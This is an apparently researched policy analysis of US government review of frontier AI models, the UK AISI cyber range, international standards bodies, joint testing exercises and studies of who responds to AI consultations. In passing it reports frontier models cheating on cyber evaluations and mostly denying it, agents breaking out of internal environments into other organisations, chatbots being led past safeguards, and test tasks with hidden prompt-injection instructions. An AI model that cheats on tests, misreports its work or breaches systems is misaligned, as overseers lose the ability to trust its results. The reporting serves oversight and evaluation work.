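1. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They must consult several White House officials and NIST.
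2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early. The aim is to help secure critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, before attackers can use the model.

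The order's 30-day window ends when the developer shares the model with trusted partners, although news reports often describe it as the 30 days before release. The government's review could therefore end well before the public gets access. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would comply.

Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping to design a pathogen would not count as a covered frontier model. The government would have to examine it under CAISI's separate agreements. The order also does not specify what should happen if a covered model does badly.

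Under its last clause, the section does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. In *Reinforces Need for Congressional Action on Comprehensive Framework* (2026), the Association for Competitive Technology, which represents app developers, acknowledged this attempt to keep the review voluntary and hoped it would succeed.

The clause protects developers less than it seems to. It prevents officials from using this section of the order to create a licence, but it does not limit their other powers. The government used one of those powers when it made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer that has seen this happen to a competitor may not feel free to refuse a request for access. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) interprets the clause as a commitment to a voluntary approach, but its full title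 describes a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications".

### Who had a say in the framework

The order told agencies to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers". It did not mention universities, civil liberties groups or the businesses that use these models, and it did not provide for public comment. American agencies don't normally have to publish a proposal and invite comments before starting a voluntary programme, because it isn't binding.

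Outside groups could still submit their views without an invitation. In May, before the order, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the White House that it was sensible to rely on technical experts from leading companies, because they know the technology best, but suggested ways to protect the process from abuse and politicisation. The group also asked for an incident reporting system that covered unreleased models, citing a case of unauthorised access to Mythos.

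The developers' role may have been smaller than the order's wording suggests. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the framework was ready by 1 August and that the White House invited companies to discuss it at a meeting on 4 August. On the day of the meeting, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see the details, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The companies may have given advice without seeing a draft. Semafor also expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, which several of the companies knew well.

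Smaller companies and open-source developers had even less of a say. In *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, Gold (2026) reported that the administration generally excluded them from its conversations.

### The White House accord and the changes at CAISI

On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says that Washington was considering giving it legal force.

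The accord and the testing agreements cover different companies. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among the five developers in the agreements of 2024 and May 2026.

The accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. According to a White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Each also committed to minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. These are checks on how a company manages its models, by auditors it hires itself and its own board, so they do not settle what government testers should do.

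On 12 October Reuters summarised a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI.

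Two former officials said in November that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The head of NIST was filling in as the centre's director, after one director lost the job within days of his appointment in April and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its research.

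### What evaluators say tests can show

UK AISI gave the best recent account of what a test can show on 1 December 2026, when it published results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the set-up. UK AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network had separate domains for corporate, management and research systems, and protections such as encrypted internal traffic and a special workstation for administrators.

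Each model started with a connection to the network but no password for the company's domains, and had to gain control of the research domain. UK AISI did not deliberately build in a way to do this. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably the time for one of its faster runs.

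Some of UK AISI's caveats suggest that the result overstates the danger to a real company:

- Nobody was defending the network. It had automated protection on its computers but no security team to notice an intruder and respond.
- UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, along with one of the security features in Windows.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.
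- A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers.

On the other hand, better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could all have improved the results, so UK AISI called them "a floor, not a ceiling". The test shows that the models can break into this network under these conditions, but not whether they could break into a bank or what the limit of their abilities is. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre likewise said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

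A failed test is harder to interpret, because GPT-5.6 Sol may lack the skill or may have needed more time or better tools. A high score can also mislead, because a model may have cheated. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked.

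Agents are especially difficult to judge by their results. Sayash Kapoor gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether it booked the right flight, so a tester who did not read every step could miss a serious mistake along the way. Reading the steps takes far longer than checking a booking, particularly when an agent has worked for 15 hours.

A government review that begins shortly before public release can also come too late, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had already broken into other organisations from internal environments the companies believed were secure.

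### Voluntary or required

The administration's main reason for keeping the review voluntary is that rules would slow American developers. The order says that the United States leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Developers also have a practical argument. The Frontier Model Forum's (2025) technical report on third-party assessment says that developers may bring in assessors at the times and to the depth most likely to produce useful results. Some assessors check whether the developer did its own tests properly, while others apply independent methods. A legal timetable could force a company to commission an assessment that is badly timed and of the wrong kind.

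Cooperation also makes tests better, because testers rely on the developer's engineers, and a company complying under protest could be much less helpful.

The Congressional Research Service lists three gaps in the voluntary approach. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. Only the first is an argument for compulsion, because a compulsory review could also use narrow criteria and last only a week.

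Requiring developers to take part would also achieve little without enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require developers to have CAISI evaluate their models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

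The number of reviews need not be a problem. The Institute counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released four models a year and every review lasted 30 days, CAISI would have fewer than two reviews under way on average. The harder task is to keep building tests that are difficult enough. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. Creating a test like that takes far longer than a 30-day review, although running one would fit within it.

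A November 2026 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, strengthened calls for compulsory testing. GAO investigators covertly tested four popular chatbots: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*, all four refused at first, but each produced an attack plan in under 12 hours after the investigators used known tricks for getting round safeguards. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the study, promised an early hearing and raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release.

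The GAO study is good evidence that the safeguards were weak, but not that a lack of testing was the cause. All four developers had signed agreements with CAISI by May 2026, and the weakness took less than a day to find. Requiring tests would have helped only if somebody could also have made the companies fix the problem. The study tested whether the chatbots would produce viable plans, not how much they would add to what an attacker could find elsewhere.

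By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals that would give the government such a power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, and the table compares them with the existing order.

| Measure | Who tests | What the government could do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nothing under the order itself |
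| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block it, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse a licence, without which the developer could not release it |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block its release if it seems unacceptably dangerous |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties. It would also have evaluators test models before a company uses them internally, which addresses the problem that the July attacks exposed. Hashim and colleagues consider delay its biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. They describe the MONITOR Act's licences as effectively a formal version of the administration's current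 approach. If they are right, choosing between voluntary and required testing partly means choosing between informal pressure and a written procedure that a company could challenge in court.

Congress would need a list of every frontier model released since June 2026 to judge the voluntary system. The list would show whether the developer offered the model for review, how long the agencies had it, what they found, and whether the developer fixed the faults before release. One refusal by a leading developer, or one release with a known and serious fault, would be strong evidence for a legal duty. A perfect record would be weaker evidence against a legal duty, because a developer has the most reason to refuse when it expects a bad result, and that may not have happened yet. Nobody outside the system can compile the list because, as CBS News points out, neither the administration nor the companies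 have to publish results or say who took part. A law that required only this disclosure would be much less burdensome than mandatory testing and would help show whether mandatory testing is necessary.

### An intelligence agency or a civilian one

The NSA is well qualified to judge whether a model's hacking abilities are dangerous. It breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, and it knows methods of attack that it cannot discuss with outsiders. NIST can measure a model's performance in unclassified tests, but it would struggle to compare that performance with secret techniques. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum made a similar argument about government expertise on weapons.

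In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. This slightly overstates the Director's authority, since the order has three departments develop the benchmark together. But they all work in secret, and the order gives the final decision to the Director.

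A team of specialists spent months on UK AISI's network and still left in an unintended shortcut involving the router. The flaw is publicly known because UK AISI published a technical report. A similar flaw in a classified benchmark could make a model look more or less capable than it is, and only people with security clearances could notice.

Liu wants the Pentagon to use federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they would not depend on money from the developers they assess. The agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when authorising cloud services for government use.

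This would make the assessors independent of developers, but not of the Pentagon, which pays them and oversees the NSA. They would be well placed to catch a technical error, but less able to tell their sponsor that it had set the wrong threshold. The proposal would also add time to a review that lasts 30 days at most.

The national security agencies that evaluate models are also customers for them. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling these agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model may be slower to recommend restricting it. It may also want to keep secret a software flaw the model has found, to use against a foreign target. A civilian agency would have less of a conflict on both points. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told AP that treating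 model safety as a national security matter also overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

Civilian control does not guarantee independence, as the reports about CAISI's staff show. Critics told AP they feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to Trump could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more of the funding OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it.

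AP did not report that anyone had changed a finding, and its account of the new reporting arrangement comes from two anonymous former officials. The centre was also never fully independent, because it belonged to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss. The change is still a reason for concern, because scientists who report to the officials responsible for promoting American AI may hesitate to write that a leading American model is unsafe.

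These arguments about error and bias could both be tested. An outside assessor with clearances could run the NSA's benchmark on the same models and see whether it led to the same decisions. If the assessor and the NSA agreed on twenty models in a row, the worry about technical error would look exaggerated. The best way to check for political pressure would be to compare the testers' original reports with the versions that reached ministers, Congress or the public. An inspector general, the official who audits a federal department from within, could do this without revealing classified details to anyone else.

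### Secret or published

On 9 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology and 26 other groups sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that Congress needs the framework to write good laws, and that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench them.

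The Center's Tim Harper made a different argument to CBS News, that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. That matters especially for an order that disclaims any power to license models while officials restrict them by other means. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued over the same question on 1 September, after asking four agencies in August for the framework's text, participants and legal basis, as its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains. In its complaint, Protect Democracy (2026) said the records would lose their value within weeks, partly because Congress was about to decide whether to renew legal protections that a related programme needed.

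The administration has not publicly defended the secrecy in detail. The Next Web suggests its best argument would be that publishing the framework would show adversaries what the government checks and what it misses. That is a good reason to withhold the tests, as is the risk that someone could train a model on the questions and make its scores nearly meaningless. But an attacker would learn almost nothing from the length of the review or the name of the agency in charge.

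Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the benchmarks classified but publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. Export controls on chips already work this way, with public limits on processor speed. A developer could design a model to fall just below a published threshold, but this matters little as long as the review is voluntary, because a developer that wants to avoid it can decline to take part.

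A public threshold would mainly help small and open-source developers. Under the order they can ask whether their model is covered, but Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing would find it complicated to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. The White House could largely address this complaint by briefing them privately, but that would not help hospitals and utilities that hope to become trusted partners. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, so that applicants can tell whether they qualify and others can tell whether the government has chosen fairly.

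Developers have more reason to worry about the publication of results. A detailed report on a weakness could help attackers before the company has fixed it, or reveal trade secrets. In October 2025, OpenAI asked for technical data that companies share with CAISI to be exempt from freedom of information law. The GAO's study shows one way to publish safely. It described the general techniques, but withheld the prompts and did not say which chatbot had produced which plan. As a result, a school choosing between the four chatbots cannot use the study to pick the safest.

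UK AISI published more than that, including the models' names, their success rates, the cost of each run and the flaws in its own test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in September that the company submitted Astra for the American review. He called the process "productive", but that gave the public no information about the model. People in the United States therefore learned from a British agency how well an American model could attack a company's network.

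The British reports also offer a way to test the case for secrecy. If attackers have used the reports, or developers have stopped giving UK AISI access because of them, the administration would have a good reason to publish less. If neither has happened, similar summaries from CAISI would probably be safe. As for the framework itself, officials could withhold only the passages that would help an adversary.

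## Which standards, and how closely to work with other governments

International standards are easy to ask for because people who want quite different things can use the same words. Submissions on the AI Action Plan also asked the government to work with testing institutes abroad, and the Trump administration has changed its position on that at least once.

### How an international standard is made

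The best-known AI standards come from two bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Since 2017 they have run a joint committee on AI, SC 42, whose members are national standards bodies. The American member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit that also runs the committee's secretariat. Companies, universities and government agencies join a national committee, which decides the country's position and sends experts to the drafting meetings.

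Member countries first vote on whether to take up a proposed standard. A working group then drafts the text and revises it after national bodies comment. In the main ballot, each country has one vote. The text passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. ISO also expects the drafters to reach consensus, meaning that no important interest maintains a serious objection, even if not everyone agrees. The process usually takes about three years. Under these rules, the United States can't pass a text by itself or block one that nearly everyone else wants.

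The finished standard is voluntary, but a buyer can require it. If a health service accepts bids only from suppliers certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI systems, suppliers that want its business have little choice but to get certified. They may then require the same of their subcontractors.

A law can also refer to a standard. Colorado's SB-205, as passed in 2024, offered a legal defence to companies that corrected a violation themselves and followed a recognised framework, and it named ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries must generally base technical regulations for products on international standards where suitable ones exist. Such references may become more common, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary but a few jurisdictions had begun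 to turn some practices into legal requirements.

### Three requests in one phrase

Some respondents, including the Frontier Model Forum, wanted the United States to lead. BSA wanted international standards to match American priorities. In practice, leading means sending experts to every meeting and bringing the first draft.

Others wanted the government to keep to existing standards. Biometric Update's *Calls for national standards grow as US AI action plan takes shape* quotes the Business Roundtable's request for standards that "build on existing widely adopted standards developed in multistakeholder venues". Intel and BSA favoured alignment with ISO/IEC standards, and a company that has already paid for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would like every government to accept it.

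The third request was to avoid conflicting foreign rules, which the Forum called "fragmentation". A developer with this worry cares more about having a single common rule than about what that rule says.

These requests can conflict in at least three ways:

- **Leading and keeping what exists.** The existing ISO/IEC standards are compromises among many countries, including China. If American officials want a text that reflects American priorities, they will sometimes have to reopen the standards that the Business Roundtable wanted to build on.
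- **Leading and avoiding conflict.** The Forum argued that American leadership would reduce fragmentation, but this is only true if other countries follow. If they don't, the result is two standards. The Forum spoke of "democratic values", which Canada or Japan could sign up to. NIST now speaks of "American values", which is harder to sell abroad.
- **Keeping what exists and avoiding conflict.** ISO/IEC 42001 mainly helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the EU's AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. The EU therefore ordered new standards, and a company with the ISO certificate may still have to do more work to sell in Europe.

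BSA appears under two of the three requests, so the conflict can arise inside a single submission.

There is also some disagreement over who should lead. ANSI asked the White House to "prioritize private-sector-led standardization efforts", with government as one participant among several, and TechNet wanted "industry-led processes". ANSI already runs the system it described, which gives the government less control than the phrase "American leadership" suggests. Officials can fund research and attend meetings, but they can't simply tell the American delegation how to vote.

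### The EU's late standards

In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These standards matter more than most because, once the Commission has accepted one and published a reference to it, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the law.

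The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures that let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts and allowed publication after one successful ballot instead of two. The missing standards were a main reason the EU postponed the legal duties, which were due to start in August 2026. The duties now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

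This is strong evidence that a law which relies on standards may have to wait for them. It is weaker evidence that committees are slow than it looks, because the Commission allowed 23 months for work that usually takes ISO about three years, and the drafters started before legislators had agreed the final text of the AI Act. The shortcut also removes a chance to object, because it skips the second ballot.

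Tests of frontier models go out of date much faster than rules on hiring software. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into UK AISI's Zero Energy network on the first attempt. If a committee had started a three-year standard around that test, the test would have been useless long before the standard was published. A standard on how to test should last longer, because it could require testers to report things that don't depend on the current model, such as how many attempts a model had, which tools it could use and how much the run cost. For its rules on general-purpose models, the EU relies on a Code of Practice, which took less time to write than a standard.

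### Who sits on the committees

ISO doesn't pay the experts who write its standards. Their employers cover the salaries and travel, often for years, which is a small expense for Microsoft but a large one for a charity. In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found that a little over half the members of the European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies.

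Companies can also get involved before a committee has a draft. NIST convenes a consortium on AI measurement that grew to more than 280 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, non-profits and local governments, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that one of its groups will write "zero drafts", early texts for the private standards bodies to develop. NIST planned to admit new members with relevant technical expertise on a first-come, first-served basis. A large firm could help write the zero draft, comment on it through the American committee, and comment again through its subsidiaries in other countries.

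Critics object most when a standard settles a question that isn't technical. An engineer can say how to measure the difference between two groups' rejection rates, but how large a difference the law should tolerate is a political decision, and a committee of company employees has no special right to make it.

The usual reply is that the people who implement standards need to help write them. A committee without them may ask for a measurement that nobody can make, and companies will ignore that standard because they follow most standards by choice. The Business Roundtable argued that the most effective AI standards come from collaboration between government, industry, civil society, academia and foreign partners. ANSI likewise wanted all affected stakeholders to take part.

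This reply justifies giving companies some seats, but not most of them. But the number of seats doesn't prove that companies get their way, because a start-up that makes hospital software, a consultant who sells compliance advice and a frontier developer all count as business and want different things from a standard. It would be more useful to know whose comments changed the text. Outsiders find this hard to check because ISO sells its standards and keeps most working drafts within the committees. The EU helps pay for some consumer and trade union representatives to take part in European standards work, but this doesn't give them a vote.

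### What testing institutes can do together

Government testing institutes can cooperate without a vote by dozens of countries. Just before an international network of these institutes first met in November 2024, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that its members work towards consensus on safety practices and decide what kinds of information to share.

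Methods are the easiest thing to share, since institutes that test the same way can use each other's results. They can also run a test jointly to see whether a result depends on the laboratory or the language. Findings about particular models are harder to share because they may include trade secrets or help an attacker. Canada's institute has argued for publishing as much as possible about purpose and method while withholding dangerous material, such as test questions on chemical weapons, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

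The network has published three joint exercises. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the third, which tested agents. The first results from that exercise came out in July 2025. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led a part on cyberattacks. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and they did not name the models.

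For Singapore's part, the institutes used 156 tasks, most of which they adapted from public benchmarks, and translated them from English into eight other languages. The tasks were of three kinds:

- The user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport.
- The user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page that the agent read contained a hidden malicious instruction.
- The user asked for something harmless that the agent could easily do in an unsafe way, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

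The agents worked with imitation tools so nobody could lose real money or data. People who knew each language marked every run as a pass or a fail. Two other models marked the same runs to test whether software could replace the human markers.

| Model | What the testers measured | Lowest language | Highest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, larger, closed weights | Tasks passed | 33% | 57% |
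| Model B, smaller, open weights | Tasks passed | 14% | 35% |
| Model C, larger, closed weights | Verdicts that differed from the human marker's | 15% | 36% |
| Model D, smaller, open weights | Verdicts that differed from the human marker's | 23% | 41% |

The pass rates are low partly for reasons other than unsafe behavior. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some tasks, if it couldn't use the tools. In English, the agents didn't complete about 30% of the harmless tasks, and translation errors in the software broke some tools. Each agent attempted each task only once per language, and a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

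The marking models were usually more lenient than people, and in one case they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They disagreed with people most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a regulator that relied on automatic marking would know least about safety in those languages. The institutes could discover this only because they had people who could read them, which is the best argument in the exercise for working together.

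The exercise also somewhat supports the claim that standards need implementers. An imitation of GitHub's search tool rejected commands that programmers normally use, so agents that behaved sensibly got errors. A daily GitHub user would probably have caught this, though such a person needn't work for a company whose model is being tested.

### Who controls a joint test

Taking part in a joint test doesn't give a country much control over it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, but Singapore ran the tasks and supplied the scoring method. Nothing in the published record shows that Kenya could have repeated the test if it had doubted a result.

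Canada also has no record of running models in any of the exercises, so money may not be the explanation. The documents don't show whether either country wanted to run them. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

Their findings are also relevant to the American request for leadership. The United States took part in the first two exercises but not the third, so it had no say in how the other institutes scored agents.

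### The network and the American part in it

The American institute founded the network in November 2024. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the UK. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name.

The United States stayed involved after missing the third exercise. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, and the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions two months later. By July 2026, when the members met in Seoul, they had finished their first guidance document, on automated tests of language models. It covers how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable and get the best performance from a model. The members intend it to complement NIST's guidance on the subject and plan to pay particular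 attention to agents next.

The network went from a first meeting to finished guidance in about seven months, far less time than an ISO standard takes. But it needed only ten friendly members to agree, and no law refers to the guidance. The network has also done less joint testing; Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after the one on agents.

UK AISI coordinates the network in 2026 and still listed the United States as a member in July, but it is less certain how active the Americans will be. Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026) reported in November that CAISI's successor had no permanent head and was moving closer to the White House.

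### What the Action Plan wanted from international bodies

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was fairly hostile to international work on AI. It said that too many efforts in bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition. It told the State and Commerce Departments to use America's position in diplomatic and standards bodies to argue for an approach that promotes innovation, reflects American values and counters authoritarian influence.

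Under the plan, the administration would stay in the standards bodies and try to lead them, as the Forum had asked. The Forum had also asked for closer coordination with UK AISI and similar institutes, but the plan's passage on international bodies includes no such task.

CAISI kept cooperating anyway. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), it cited the plan and used its terms to justify belonging to the network, where it said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". The document also noted that the network's early consensus resembled CAISI's draft guidance, which, if true, means cooperation had served American influence quite well.

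### The dispute over British access

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the American government had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

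Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to some American organisations. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. OpenAI also submitted Astra to the American review, so the two tests may have happened in the order the White House wanted.

The official's argument has some merit, since it makes sense to fix flaws in American power companies' software before more people can use a model that finds them. But UK AISI tests models under agreements with their developers, and Britain already shares intelligence with the United States. The institute seems less likely to cause a leak than many of the companies that get early access.

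Testing in sequence also takes longer than running the tests together. If the American review took its full 30 days and the British one three weeks, the developer would wait more than seven weeks instead of just over four. A developer in a hurry would probably skip the British test, because it is voluntary and the developer's own government isn't asking for it. The Forum had wanted coordination partly to make it easier to deploy American models abroad.

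On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that month that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

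Britain has also been making arrangements that don't depend on Washington. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) reports that Britain renewed a partnership with Canada in October. The two countries will work on compatible AI security standards, look into coordinated tests and staff exchanges, and share sensitive reports through existing intelligence channels. Leading American developers sell in both countries, so if the two agree on a standard without the United States, American companies may have to meet a foreign rule that their government had no part in writing.

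## Whether business dominates consultations: what studies of submissions find

People who say that business dominates a consultation may mean that companies send most of the comments, supply most of the evidence, or get what they ask for. Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose 900 people each send a paragraph opposing a policy, and a trade association sends fifteen pages with sixty footnotes. Individuals have sent most of the comments and the association has supplied most of the evidence, but neither has any influence if the official in charge had already decided. Studies of AI consultations have mostly counted comments and citations, because influence is much harder to measure.

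### Who sends the comments

Carvão and colleagues used a language model to sort all 10,068 responses to the White House's 2025 request. The model assigned responses to a group (Big Tech, Small Tech or Civil Society), labeled their outlook on AI, and discarded any that offered no serious opinion on policy. After the researchers corrected a few mistakes by hand, there were 16 responses from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech, 9,318 from Civil Society and 485 discards.

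On these figures, technology companies sent less than 3% of the comments that the researchers kept. But the figures can't show how much business as a whole wrote, because the researchers counted trade associations and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase and Boeing, as civil society. Their instructions to the model put "all trade associations or councils, regardless of the industry they represent" in that group, along with individuals, charities, universities and governments. The group therefore includes both the US Chamber of Commerce and an animator worried about her job. In one of their corrections, the researchers moved a non-profit made up of technology companies from Big Tech to Civil Society. They did not name it, but the description would fit the Frontier Model Forum.

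The figure of 16 is also not much of a finding, because the researchers gave the model a list of 16 companies to treat as Big Tech, and the total matches the length of the list. A submission from Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, would have counted as Small Tech.

As a check, Carvão and colleagues compared two language models, which agreed on the group about 99% of the time and on the outlook about 85%. High agreement on the group is unsurprising when the instructions name the companies, and two models can make the same mistake. The researchers then rewrote the instructions and gave no agreement figures for the final version, which called for the label "National Security Hawk" on comments that stressed American leadership in a global race. The White House had asked how to sustain American dominance, so a respondent who politely echoed the question could receive that label.

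These problems matter less for the working paper's main purpose of describing what different groups wanted. For that, the researchers also read 45 submissions closely, 31 of them from technology companies, venture capital firms and industry associations. They chose the 45 by judgement, so the sample is a good guide to companies' positions but can't be used to estimate how many companies made submissions.

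The IAPP made a more useful count, finding that organisations of all kinds sent about 755 of the roughly 10,000 comments. If the IAPP and Carvão and colleagues identified companies in the same way, technology firms alone made up about a third of those organisations, and banks, manufacturers and trade associations would add to the business share. On that assumption, businesses were a large share of the organisations that commented, though a small share of all respondents.

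The same pattern appears abroad. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared an Australian consultation on responsible AI, a Colombian one on a national AI roadmap, and a 2024 consultation on open-weight models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). They counted firms and trade associations separately for Australia and the United States, so the two groups can be added together. The percentages in the table come from their counts.

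| | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published comments | 447 | 326 | 73 |
| From individuals | 161 | 241 | 1 |
| From firms | 106 | 30 | 18, including any associations |
| From trade associations | 30 | 9 | No separate count |
| Business share of all comments | 30% | 12% | 25% |
| Business share of comments from organisations | 48% | 46% | Unclear |

Business looks more than twice as prominent in Australia as in the United States, but nearly all of the difference comes from the number of individuals who commented. Business sent a little under half of the comments from organisations in each country. People can therefore argue either way about whether business dominates AI consultations by choosing whether to count individuals.

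The Colombian figures are harder to interpret. The ministry's online form asked about people's ethnicity, sex and expertise more than about their employers, so Aaronson and Moreno could not reliably tell who was writing for an organisation. The form was open for little more than a week, and academics sent 42 of the 73 responses.

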